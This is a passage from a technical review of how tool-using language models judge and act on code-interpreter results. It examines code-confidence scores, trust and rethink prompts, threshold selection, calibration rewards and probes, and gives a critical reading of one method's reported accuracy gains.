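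This dilution matters because a single token can make a program wrong. Gros and Devanbu give an example of a GPT-4o function with only one error, a wrong comparison sign. They also had stronger models repair faulty programs with as few changes as possible. For GPT-4o's failures on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, the repairs replaced an average of 7.5 tokens, or 16% of the program. On the harder LiveCodeBench problems, the average was 97 tokens, or 46%. An average over the whole block is therefore better suited to detecting faults that run through a program than small slips.

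Using the lowest token probability in the block would reveal a single point of doubt, but it has its own length bias. Longer programs tend to score lower because they contain more harmless choices, such as variable names, that the model can be unsure about.

The formula also uses the highest probability at each position, even when the model wrote a different token. If the model gives `<` a probability of 0.60 and `<=` a probability of 0.35, then writes `<=`, the score uses 0.60 instead of 0.35.

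This makes no difference for two of the models Xu and colleagues tested, ToRL-7B and VerlTool-7B, because they always wrote the most probable token. SimpleTIR and ReTool chose at random from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.7, so any token with a probability of 0.7 or more was certain to be chosen. The recorded probability could therefore differ from the chosen token's only when the model was unsure and no token reached 0.7, which is when an accurate score is most useful.

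### A score that ignores the output

Code confidence depends only on the code, so the score stays the same even if the interpreter returns an empty output, an error message or a negative number of eggs. In the logarithm example from the corruption tests, the one-line program would have the same score whether the interpreter returned 7.047 or the false 8.456. Since the program is simple, that score would probably be high, and if the interpreter returned 8.456, the trust prompt would push the model towards the false number.

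*Thesis Proposal* (Mao, 2026) suggests lowering a model's confidence when a tool returns something unexpected. The method would sort returns into categories such as success, error and empty, and use the model's token probabilities to estimate how likely the model thought each category was. It would then multiply the confidence from earlier steps by the probability of the category that occurred. If the model had given an error a 5% chance and then got one, only 5% of the earlier confidence would remain.

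The proposal includes a test of this on tool-use benchmarks. Even if it works, the categories are too coarse to catch silent errors, because outputs of 17 and 18 would both count as successes.

### Does confident code follow from good reasoning?

Xu and colleagues argue that a model writes code more confidently when the reasoning before it is sound. To check this, they used a process reward model, which is trained to grade the steps of a solution, to score the reasoning before each code block. The scores rose roughly in line with code confidence. They plot this relationship but give no correlation coefficient.

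The plot supports a link between the model's confidence in its code and the quality of its reasoning, at least as another model judges it. It doesn't show that code written with high confidence returns correct results. Easy problems could produce both good reasoning and high confidence, and a model can reason well but still make a mistake in the program.

A model can also be confident in code that follows from bad reasoning. It generates the code after the reasoning, so a clear but mistaken plan makes the code easy to predict. In the earlier example of a car that drives out at 30 km/h and back at 60, suppose the model has written that it should average the two speeds. The tokens in `(30 + 60) / 2` will then probably all have high probabilities, even though the correct average is 40 km/h.

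A direct test would use a reliability table and an AUROC to compare the model's confidence in its code with whether the execution result was correct. Xu and colleagues don't report such a test, although they had a prompt for labeling whether the code's result was correct.

### Token probability as a predictor of correct code

*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for programming problems. Five models from OpenAI and Google wrote programs for 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL. One of the paper's scores was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. This is the same calculation as code confidence, because the models always wrote the most probable token in the programs being scored. The score's AUROC ranged from 0.529 to 0.761 across the 15 combinations of model and language.

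Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in Python show why calibration alone is a poor guide. The geometric mean was very well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.015, but its AUROC was only 0.580. The model got 91% of the problems right and was highly confident on almost all of them, so its average confidence matched its accuracy even though the score barely separated correct programs from wrong ones. The lowest token probability was very poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.824, but its AUROC of 0.762 makes it the better score for choosing which programs to question.

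In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, closer in size to most of Xu and colleagues' models. They computed 17 scores for programs from two problem sets. The best score for each combination of model and problem set had an AUROC of only 0.598 to 0.696, and no score was consistently the best.

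Their findings also suggest that scoring a program by its least confident tokens won't always help, because failing programs were often confident even on those tokens. In one example, CodeLlama wrote two solutions to a problem that required comparing every pair of elements in a list. One compared only neighboring elements, yet its average token confidence was similar to that of the solution that compared every pair. Accepting only the most confident programs didn't reliably raise the share that passed. Recalibration made the scores more accurate as probabilities, but they still predicted little more than the overall pass rate.

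The made-up scores in the reliability table, which have an AUROC of 0.71, show roughly how useful such a signal is. If the system trusted only the top group, it would accept 100 results, 20 of them wrong, and ask the model to reconsider 48 correct results.

These studies used programming benchmarks, where a program often has to handle many inputs. A program in a mathematics trace usually follows a long stretch of reasoning and needs to print only one correct value. Token probability may be a better or worse predictor of correctness in mathematics traces, so a builder should test how well it predicts correctness on the system's own traces.

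### Asking the model, or having it write more programs

Bouchard and colleagues compared several alternatives on the same problems. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the five models:

| Signal | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.580–0.761 | 0.551–0.638 | 0.529–0.678 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.705–0.783 | 0.599–0.705 | 0.602–0.679 |
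| Stated confidence | 0.597–0.795 | 0.548–0.623 | 0.535–0.739 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.752–0.830 | 0.529–0.687 | 0.647–0.818 |
| Agreement among programs | 0.826–0.867 | 0.616–0.690 | 0.657–0.782 |

For stated confidence, the model rated its program on a six-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". Another score was the probability the model gave to the word "True" when judging whether its program was correct. This probability usually worked better than the stated rating, perhaps because it can reflect smaller differences in confidence than a six-step scale can.

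To measure agreement, Bouchard and colleagues had the model write ten more programs for the same problem, choosing tokens partly at random. The score was the share of these programs that another model judged to behave the same way as the first. Scores based on agreement had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations, and five extra programs worked nearly as well as ten.

With a code interpreter, the system can run the programs and compare what they print. Suppose the first program prints 17. Of ten more programs, seven also print 17, two print 18 and one fails, so the agreement score is 0.7.

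Bouchard and colleagues also measured how scattered the whole set of programs was:

1 − H / ln 11, where H = −Σ P ln P

P is the share of the 11 programs that fall in a given group, where programs in the same group behave alike, and the sum runs over the groups. The shares are 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11, so the spread is about 0.68. If the first program had instead been one of the two that printed 18, the spread would still be 0.68, but the agreement score would be only 0.1. The agreement score is therefore more useful for deciding whether to accept a particular result.

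Comparing programs can't expose a mistake the model makes every time, as happened with the repeated specifications in Vaccarino and colleagues' experiment. Disagreement is a good reason to doubt a result, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is right. Extra programs also take time and tokens, so a builder might request them only when a conflict arises.

Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, compared programs by symbolic execution, which traces how a program behaves for general inputs instead of particular numbers. They used the amount of disagreement between programs to decide when a model should withhold its program, and this worked much better than token probabilities. They report a false positive rate of 0.02%, but a system can achieve a low rate by withholding many correct programs too. They also call the link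 between disagreement and correctness strong in their abstract but weak in their list of contributions.

### Signals inside the model

Yang and colleagues used linear probes to look for evidence in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, using weights learned from labeled examples. The researchers applied the probes just after the model received its first result from the code interpreter.

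The probes separated correct results from corrupted ones almost perfectly. The AUROC was 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-31B. So the models' activations contained enough information to tell the two kinds of result apart, even though the same models had adopted between 20% and 55% of the smaller errors in the main test. (Yang and colleagues also tried altering the activations to make the models more skeptical.)

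Unlike code confidence, a probe at this point can react to the output. But these probes learned to detect tampering, which is easier to recognize than a bug. Half of the corrupted numbers had the wrong sign, and all differed from what the simple calculation in the code should return. When the code is wrong, the output still matches what the code computes, so the same probe might miss the error. A builder would need to train and test a probe on natural errors, with access to the model's activations, which commercial services don't usually provide.

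There is some evidence that probes can find errors in code too. Gros and Devanbu trained probes on a small model that read programs written by much larger ones. The probes estimated which lines would need editing, with a Brier skill score of about 0.2. This approach doesn't need the larger model's activations, and scoring each line separately avoids the dilution caused by averaging over the whole block. Rathnasuriya and Yang also found differences between the activations for passing and failing programs that didn't show up in the token probabilities, though they describe this analysis as exploratory.

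### How tools change stated confidence

A model can also state how confident it is in its final answer, after it has seen what its tools returned. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, studied how this confidence changes with the type of tool. They tested Qwen2.5-3B without a tool, with a prompt to use one, and after reinforcement learning with one. They then averaged its stated confidence over the questions that it got wrong in all three settings, so lower numbers are better:

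| Problem set | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Web search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Web search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code interpreter | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code interpreter | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code interpreter | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Web search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and the code interpreter made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because a faulty program can stop with an error, while a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant.

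The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the questions and training also differed between the two tools. Prompting the model to use code also cut its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.2% to 4.4%, so failed programs may account for some of the lost confidence. The averages cover only wrong answers, so they don't show whether confidence in right answers also fell. Even after training with the code interpreter, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was at least 0.868 on every problem set.

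To improve calibration, Xuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence. One version subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward. For an answer with stated confidence q, the reward is

1 − w(1 − q)² if the answer is right

−wq² if the answer is wrong

where w sets the weight of the penalty. With w = 1, a right answer with zero confidence earns 0, the same as a wrong answer with zero confidence. The model therefore gains little from attempting hard questions. If it has a 10% chance of being right and states a confidence of 0.1, its average reward is only 0.01. When Xuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B this way with web search, its ECE on Natural Questions was 0.091, compared with 0.528 after ordinary training, but its accuracy was 22.3% instead of 43.1%.

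Their own reward keeps right and wrong answers apart:

1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) if the answer is right

−β₂q² if the answer is wrong

The reward is now at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one. With β₁ and β₂ both set to 0.5 for illustration, the average reward for the same 10% attempt is about 0.105.

The two weights need to be equal if the model is to state its true chance of being right. For a chance p, the average reward is highest when

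q = pβ₁ / (pβ₁ + (1 − p)β₂),

which equals p only if β₁ = β₂ (or if p is 0 or 1). If β₁ were twice β₂, a model with an even chance of being right would earn most by stating a confidence of 0.67.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-3B kept its accuracy on Natural Questions, at 45.5%. Its ECE was 0.303, and its AUROC was 0.699, compared with 0.600 after ordinary training.

With the code interpreter, the reward brought the model's stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy, but did less to help it tell right answers from wrong ones. The ECE fell from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024, from 0.687 to 0.519 on AIME 2025, and from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the AUROC rose only from 0.489 to 0.548, which is still little better than chance. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.622 to 0.636.

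## Setting the threshold and wording the two prompts

Xu and colleagues use code confidence in a method called Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration. After each run, their software compares the confidence score with a threshold, λ, and inserts one of two short prompts into the trace. The model then continues as if it had written the prompt itself. The method needs no training, but it needs the model's token probabilities and a way to add text in the middle of a response, which not every commercial service offers.

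### The steering loop

The software watches for the marker that opens an output block, because a model writes it when it has finished its code and expects a result. In outline:

```
repeat:
    let the model write until it opens an output block or gives a final answer
    if it gave a final answer: stop
    code   = the latest code block
    result = what the interpreter returns for code
    C      = code confidence of the block
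    add result to the trace
    if C >= λ: add the trust prompt
    otherwise: add the rethink prompt
```

The trust prompt expresses "great confidence in the code above" and adds "i should believe the code execution result". The rethink prompt begins "I have no confidence in the code above" and suggests "optimizing it" or reconsidering the reasoning.

In the 17-versus-18 problem, the code scored 0.974, above the threshold of 0.96. After the trust prompt, the model wrote that it had made an error in its manual calculations, and answered 17. In the polygon problem, the code scored 0.968 and the model correctly answered 8. These traces show how the loop works, but not how much the prompt contributed. The steered polygon attempt used a different program from the unsteered one, so the attempts had diverged before the software inserted anything.

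Models mark their code and output in different ways, so the software has to look for each model's markers. *ATTC Tool-integrated Reasoning*, the repository for the released code, lists a prompt format for each model.

Xu and colleagues don't describe a limit on rethink prompts. A model that keeps writing low-confidence code could therefore receive one after every run until it reaches its cap on runs or tokens. If the software allows only one run, as Li and colleagues' does by default, the model can rewrite its program but can't run the new version. It seems sensible to allow one rethink prompt per trace and reserve at least one run for the revised code.

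The score also covers only the latest code block. Suppose a model's first program returns a wrong side length of 7, and its next program computes `7 ** 2`. The second program is so simple that it will probably score high, and the model will get the trust prompt even though the area is based on the wrong length.

### When trusting beats rethinking

Let p be the chance that a result is right, given its score, and r the chance that the model ends up right after a rethink prompt. If the model follows the trust prompt and the result answers the question, the model's answer is right with probability p. The system should therefore trust the result when p is greater than r. If p is greater than r at high scores and less than r at low scores, λ should be set to the score where they are equal.

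A low p alone does not justify rethinking. On a very hard problem, a result with a 30% chance of being right is still worth accepting if r, the model's chance of being right after rethinking, is only 25%. This chance resembles the fallback accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured, except that a model that rethinks can still see the result.

Suppose confidence in the code is high on 70 out of 100 problems. On those 70, the code's result is right 90% of the time, and rethinking would be right 82% of the time. On the other 30, the code's result is right 50% of the time, and rethinking would be right 60% of the time.

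| Policy | Right, high confidence | Right, low confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| Always rethink | 57.4 | 18 | 75.4 |
| Trust if high, rethink if low | 63 | 18 | 81 |

Steering gets three more answers right than always trusting, all in the low-confidence group. If rethinking were right only 50% of the time in that group, steering would get 78 right, the same as always trusting, and at 45% it would get only 76.5. Always rethinking would beat steering, with 82.4 right, if rethinking were right 92% of the time in the high-confidence group. So even a score that separates right results from wrong ones is useful for steering only if the better choice differs between the two groups.

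It helps to split r into two rates. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, measures an extra step by its correction rate c, the share of wrong answers it fixes, and its corruption rate γ, the share of right answers it breaks. If the starting answer is the execution result, then

r = p(1 − γ) + (1 − p)c,

and rethinking beats trusting when

p < c / (c + γ).

A correction rate of 32.5% and a corruption rate of 12.5% fit both groups in the example. The break-even point is 0.325 / 0.45, or about 72%, so λ should be the score at which about 72% of results are right. In practice, the two rates probably vary with the score, since the problems that lead to low-scoring code may also be harder to repair.

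The formula shows why rethinking is risky when most results are already right. Reitich cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 GSM8K problems, and the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so even a review that corrected all nine would have lowered the total if it also changed ten right answers to wrong ones.

Rethinking also uses tokens. If each rethink adds 800 tokens, the 30 in the example use 24,000 tokens to gain three right answers, or 8,000 per extra right answer. If rethinking were right 51% of the time in the low-confidence group, the same tokens would gain only 0.3 right answers, or 80,000 tokens per extra right answer. A builder can account for these tokens by rethinking only when r exceeds p by some minimum margin, which lowers λ.

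### How much doubt damages right answers

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, measured both effects on mathematics problems that each model solved only some of the time. Theron cut off written solutions just after a wrong step, or at a similar depth in a correct solution, then added a tag that put the model's confidence at either 10% or 95% and had the model continue from there. In one version, Theron also instructed the model to re-examine its work if the tag was below 50%.

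The comparison resembles a rethink prompt against a trust prompt, although these models wrote no code. With the instruction to re-examine, the low tag had these effects relative to the high one:

| Model | Gain after a wrong step | Loss after right steps | Share of flagged steps that must be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 35.0 points | 9.1 points | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0 points | 5.8 points | 27.7% |
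| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 points | 22.8 points | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.5 points | 11.0 points | 81.4% |

The last column is the break-even point, which is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. A system that flags steps for Qwen2.5-7B could be wrong about 70% of the time and still help, while the same system would harm Mistral-7B. The figure for Phi-4 is uncertain because it is based on only 18 correct openings and the loss could be due to chance. Still, the models differ enough that two with equally informative scores could need very different thresholds.

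The chance of a false alarm also grows with the length of a trace. A system that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps has about a 22.6% chance of flagging at least one of five correct steps. Theron treats this as a 22.6-point loss of accuracy, but that assumes every false alarm ruins the solution. For Qwen2.5-7B, a false alarm lowered accuracy by only 5.8 points, so the expected loss would be closer to 1.3 points.

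The signal to rethink has to come from a source such as token probabilities, not from the confidence these models state. The confidence they stated after each step averaged between 95% and 99.9% at their first error, about the same as in correct solutions.

### The published threshold

Xu and colleagues used λ = 0.96 in all their main experiments. They also varied λ from 0.85 to 1.00 for two models, ToRL-7B and ReTool-32B, and plotted average accuracy on five problem sets. Accuracy was stable from 0.93 to 0.98 and fell at both extremes.

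They attribute the drops in accuracy to models that trust the tool completely when λ is very low and ignore it when λ is very high. The explanation is reasonable for low values. But at λ = 1.00, almost every result gets the rethink prompt, which asks the model to reconsider its code and reasoning, not to ignore the tool. This is close to the "always rethink" policy in the example, and accuracy may have fallen because rethinking turned right answers into wrong ones.

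The low end, a threshold of 0.85, is probably close to "always trust". The axis labels in the plot of code confidence against reasoning quality are probably swapped. As labeled, code confidence runs from 0.50 to 0.75 and reasoning quality from 0.90 to 0.98, which would put every plotted point far below the threshold and wouldn't fit the two published scores of 0.974 and 0.968. If the labels are swapped, typical code confidence scores lie between 0.90 and 0.98, and nearly all code passes at 0.85.

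The flat range in average accuracy doesn't show that 0.96 sorts results well. Accuracy should be somewhat flat near the best λ, because a small change there affects only results with scores close to it, and trusting and rethinking work equally well for those results. But the stable range here covers most of the typical scores, so a change in λ within it can switch the advice on many problems while average accuracy stays steady. Both published traces got the trust prompt at 0.96 and would have got the rethink prompt at 0.98.

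The sweep also used the same five problem sets as the main results, so the threshold of 0.96 may be partly tuned to those problems. The wide stable range limits how much that tuning could have improved the results, but only for the two models in the sweep.

### Why 0.96 may not carry over

A model's probabilities can separate right choices from wrong ones in one setting but not in another. *SPORK* (2026) reports the probability Qwen3-32B gave to the name of the tool it was about to call. In thinking mode on the GAIA benchmark, the average was 0.90 when the choice was right and 0.46 when it was wrong. In non-thinking mode on another benchmark, both averages were about 0.979. A threshold of 0.7 would be useful in the first setting, but it would let through nearly every mistake in the second.

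Sampling temperature can shift the score too. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, and lowering it raises the probability of the most likely one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of about 0.975 and 0.025 at 0.6. Software may report probabilities from before or after this adjustment, so the same code could score above or below the 0.96 threshold. Xu and colleagues ran their models at temperatures from 0 to 1, but their formula appears to use unadjusted probabilities, so anyone who copies their threshold should use those too.

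A few uncertain tokens lower the score less in a long program than in a short one, so a threshold chosen on short calculations will be too lenient with long scripts. Comments and standard import lines can also raise the score, since they add predictable tokens without making the program more likely to be right.

Harder problems can make a high score less reliable. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested a similar rule for ending a model's reasoning early, which accepted a trial answer when the geometric mean of its token probabilities passed 0.95. Across 25 combinations of model and problem set, the accepted answer was wrong 44% of the time on average, and up to 69% of the time on AIME problems. A score of 0.95 therefore can't be read as a 95% chance of being right. These errors don't prove that stopping early was a mistake, since the model might have failed on the same problems if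 it had continued.

*VideoAuto-R1* (2026) reports that one fixed threshold worked well across several sets of questions about videos, where the scored answers were usually under ten tokens long. Programs vary much more in length and content.

### Setting λ on held-out problems

A builder can estimate p and r directly by continuing the same trace in different ways:

1. Collect a few hundred problems with known answers that resemble the ones the system will face.
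2. Run the model on each problem until it receives an execution result. Save the trace and the code confidence.
3. From that saved point, continue several times with the trust prompt, several times with the rethink prompt and several times with no prompt.
4. Grade the final answers and count the tokens.

For problem i, let T_i be the share of right answers after the trust prompt and R_i the share after the rethink prompt. With N problems, the accuracy at any threshold is

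A(λ) = (1/N) × (sum of T_i where C_i ≥ λ + sum of R_i where C_i < λ).

The builder can try every value of λ on the saved answers without running the model again. T_i is a better guide than whether the result was right, because models sometimes ignore the trust prompt and some results are only intermediate values. The continuations without a prompt serve as a baseline for checking whether either prompt helps.

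If a range of thresholds does about equally well, a value near the middle is safer than the one that scored highest, whose lead may be partly luck. Suppose the test has 300 problems with the same mix as the example, so 90 have low confidence. With one continuation per prompt, the standard error of the ten-point advantage from rethinking is about five points, so a much smaller advantage would be hard to tell from noise.

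The last step is to run the full loop on a fresh set of problems, because the saved continuations cover only one decision per trace. In the real loop, an early prompt changes the code the model writes later.

The best setting may be no steering at all. In one of Reitich's arithmetic experiments, accuracy fell from 85% to 65% when a model re-solved problems while shown another model's worked solution. Rates estimated on separate problems predicted a loss at every level of difficulty, so applying the rule correctly ruled out the extra step each time.

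Such estimates can fail if the mix of problems changes. When the same two models swapped roles, Reitich's overall rates predicted accuracy with an average error of about 0.8 points if the mix stayed the same. The average error rose to 7.1 points when the test contained only one level of difficulty, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. A builder whose users start asking harder questions should therefore set λ again.

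*LYNX* (2025), another method for ending reasoning early, sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out errors to limit how often the system makes a particular kind of mistake. The same technique could limit how often a steering system trusts wrong results. But it wouldn't show whether rethinking does any better, so a builder would still need to compare the two prompts.

### Wording the prompts

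A single sentence in a model's reasoning can change how often it calls a tool. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" near the end of a model's reasoning, then let the model answer directly or call a tool. Across nine open models and two tasks, the rate of tool calls was a median of 20.6 percentage points higher with the sentence expressing doubt than with the one expressing confidence.

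The models were poor at judging when to act on the sentence. Only 42% of the decisions they changed suited their ability, meaning that the model called for help on a problem it had failed alone or answered one it had solved. That was two percentage points better than changing decisions at random. If models treat trust and rethink prompts the same way, they won't correct for a bad score, so the system has to pick the right cases for them.

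Xu and colleagues' trust prompt can stop a model from making a useful check. In the earlier example of the car's average speed, the code would probably score high although it computes the wrong average, and the prompt would discourage the model from noticing the mistake. The prompt is even more harmful after an error message or an empty output, and it can appear there because the score depends only on the code. The software should check the output first and never add the trust prompt after a failed run.

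A rethink prompt carries the opposite risk, that the model will look for a fault until it finds one. In one test in *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science problems, five models reviewed their own answers, making 342 worse and 233 better. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had found a problem that didn't exist. The harm was greatest on easy questions, probably because more of the initial answers were right.

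Neutral wording may help. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) asked models to review steps whose confidence was below 0.5, using a prompt that didn't tell them to correct errors, and results improved overall. The paper warns that very directive prompts can make a model obey without thinking. The review prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the model not to assume that the answer is right or wrong, and to report an error only if it can identify a specific one.

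Neutral wording still needs to tell the model what to do. In Theron's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B recovered from 27.5% of wrong steps with the low tag alone and 38.0% when the tag came with an instruction to re-examine. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding the instruction raised recovery from 20.8% to 32.5% but also increased the damage to right solutions from 13.0 to 22.8 points.

Xu and colleagues' rethink prompt sensibly directs doubt at the code and reasoning rather than the interpreter. But "optimizing" code usually means making it faster, which wouldn't fix a missing condition. The wording is also very strong for a score just under the threshold, since the prompts describe the model as having "great confidence" in its code at 0.961 but none at 0.959. A builder could leave out the prompt when the score is close to λ, where neither choice has much advantage.

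A more precise rethink prompt could read: "The interpreter ran this code as written, but the code may not match the question. I should check the inputs, the conditions and the range, and keep the result unless I find a specific mistake." This wording is meant to keep the model from redoing the arithmetic by hand. A matching trust prompt could read: "This result is probably right. I should use it in the remaining steps unless I can name a specific mistake in the code." Both prompts are untested suggestions, and it is safe to say that the interpreter ran the code as written only where nobody can tamper with its output.

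A system can also give the model the same instruction every time, without using a score. In one of the instructions for their corruption tests, Yang and colleagues tell the model to compare the result with the task's constraints and anything it can work out independently, then base its answer on that comparison. This instruction is a useful baseline, because a steering system that can't beat it isn't worth the added complexity.

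### What to look for in the logs

For every run, the log should record the code, the output, the score, the inserted prompt and the final answer. These are the main failures to look for:

| Failure | Sign in the log |
|---|---|
| The model ignores the trust prompt | The final answer contradicts a result that the model was told to trust |
| The trust prompt endorses a bad run | The prompt follows an error message, an empty output or an impossible value |
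| Rethinking breaks a right answer | The first result matches the reference answer, but the final answer doesn't |
| The model only appears to rethink | It writes "let me re-examine" and then repeats the same code or argument |
| The model gets stuck | Several rethink prompts in one trace, or a response that hits the token limit |
| The threshold no longer separates results | Nearly every run gets the same prompt |
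| The software scores the wrong text | The scored block isn't the code that the interpreter ran |

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some Tool Ignored cases remained because models didn't always follow the prompts. Finding these cases requires a log that shows which results answer the question and which are intermediate values.

Words that signal reconsideration are a poor sign that a model has found an error. With the low tag and the instruction to re-examine, Llama-3.1-8B used such words in 92.3% of its continuations after a wrong step and 91.7% of those after a right one. It reached the correct answer in only 32.5% of those after a wrong step. Anyone checking the logs should therefore compare the code and the answers before and after the prompt.

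Responses that hit the token limit need to be counted separately, because the model might have reached the right answer with more tokens. When Llama-3.1-8B continued from a wrong step, 8% to 12% of its responses hit the limit if it was instructed to re-examine, compared with 5% to 9% if it wasn't. If responses to rethink prompts often hit the limit, the model needs a larger limit or fewer of these prompts.

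## Judging whether steering raises final accuracy

A steering system is worth building only if models give more right answers with it than without it. Xu and colleagues tested steering on eight open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, using five sets of mathematics problems. They report that average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Accuracy improved in 39 of the 40 combinations of model and problem set and stayed the same in the other.

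Three of the models were also tested on AIME 2025, which wasn't used to study the threshold. With steering, pass@1 rose from 27.8% to 32.2% for ToRL-7B, from 30.0% to 36.7% for Effective TIR-7B and from 28.9% to 33.3% for SimpleTIR-7B. The number of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose by two for ToRL-7B and by one for each of the others.

Steering also reduced the share of errors that were Tool Ignored cases in the four models that Xu and colleagues audited, but this share can fall without any gain in accuracy. Suppose a model makes 450 errors on 1,000 problems, and 90 of them (20%) are Tool Ignored cases. If steering only fixes 50 of those cases, the model makes 400 errors, and the share falls to 40/400, or 10%. If steering also makes the model accept 50 wrong results that it would have rejected in favor of a right answer, the model is back at 450 errors, yet the share is even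 lower, at 40/450, or 8.9%.

The consistency of the accuracy results is some evidence that steering helps, since a method with no effect should produce about as many losses as gains. But a difference in setup between the steered and unsteered runs could also shift nearly every score in the same direction.

### One problem set supplies much of the gain

SimpleTIR-7B's average gain of 5.0 points combines a 16.6-point gain on Minerva Math with an average gain of about 2.2 points on the other four problem sets. The table gives the same split for all eight models. Its last column weights every problem equally, whereas Xu and colleagues' reported average weights every problem set equally.

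| Model | Gain on Minerva | Average gain on the other four | Reported average gain | Gain over all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL-7B | 10.3 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Effective TIR-7B | 11.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| VerlTool-7B | 12.5 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 16.6 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| ReTool-32B | 6.3 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| SimpleTIR-32B | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| ReTool-4B | 7.7 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
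| DemyAgent-4B | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |

If steering helped equally on all five sets, Minerva would contribute 20% of the gain. For the four 7B models, it contributes between 39% and 66%.

Minerva consists of 272 undergraduate science and mathematics problems from MIT course materials, according to *AlphaOne* (2025), a paper on controlling how long models reason. Xu and colleagues don't explain why steering helps so much more on Minerva. The models start with low scores on it, so they have more errors to fix. Even so, SimpleTIR-7B's 16.6-point gain is equivalent to fixing 24% of its errors and adding none.

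Answer format is another possible cause. Many science problems end in a rounded number with a unit, and a strict grader may reject a right answer in an unexpected form. If the trust prompt leads the model to copy the interpreter's number directly, more of its answers may match the reference without the model understanding the problems any better. This is only a guess, but someone with the traces could check it by reading the answers that changed from wrong to right.

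The 32B models show a different pattern. ReTool-32B has the largest reported gain, 7.5 points, but 5.2 of those points come from nine more correct answers on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Scores in *AceMath* (2024), a paper on training mathematics models, show that these sets have only 30 and 40 problems. The version of OlympiadBench described in *CoRT* (2025) has 675 problems, which fits the scores Xu and colleagues report. When every problem counts equally, ReTool-32B gains 3.7 points, and the range of gains across the eight models narrows to 3.2 to 5.1 points.

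### One problem can be worth three points

One problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC. For four of the eight models, the whole gain on AIME 2024 is one extra right answer, and for three of them the same is true of AMC. The AIME 2025 results also come from only 30 problems. If the pass@1 figures average three runs, ToRL-7B improved from 25 to 29 right answers in 90 attempts.

Repeated runs can reduce the noise from random token choices. Xu and colleagues say they averaged results over three random seeds, but ToRL-7B and VerlTool-7B ran at temperature 0, where a new seed gives nearly the same answers. More seeds also can't make up for having only 30 problems, because steering might do better or worse on a different 30.

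The published scores also look more like single runs than averages of three. An average over three runs of AMC could be any multiple of about 0.83, yet all 16 AMC scores are multiples of 2.5. All 16 Minerva scores match a whole number of right answers out of 272. This is expected for the two models run at temperature 0, but the other six sampled their tokens partly at random. The unsteered Effective TIR-7B's score of 42.3% on AIME 2024 doesn't match any whole number of right answers out of 90, so it can't be an average of three runs.

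### The unsteered scores may be too low

Some of the models scored higher without steering in the papers that introduced them. In several cases, the developers' unsteered score is close to the steered score that Xu and colleagues report:

| Model and problem set | Developers' score, unsteered | Xu and colleagues, unsteered | Xu and colleagues, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL-7B, AMC 2023 | 75.0 | 65.0 | 72.5 |
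| ReTool-32B, AIME 2024 | 67.0 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| VerlTool-7B, MATH-500 | 83.2 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| VerlTool-7B, OlympiadBench | 50.5 | 49.8 | 50.5 |
| VerlTool-7B, AIME 2024 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| VerlTool-7B, AMC 2023 | 70.0 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| VerlTool-7B, Minerva | 31.6 | 31.6 | 44.1 |

The VerlTool scores come from *VerlTool* (2025), which describes software for training models to use tools and reports results for two versions of its mathematics model. The table uses the version whose Minerva score matches. If Xu and colleagues used that version, steering barely changed the scores outside Minerva compared with the developers' own results.

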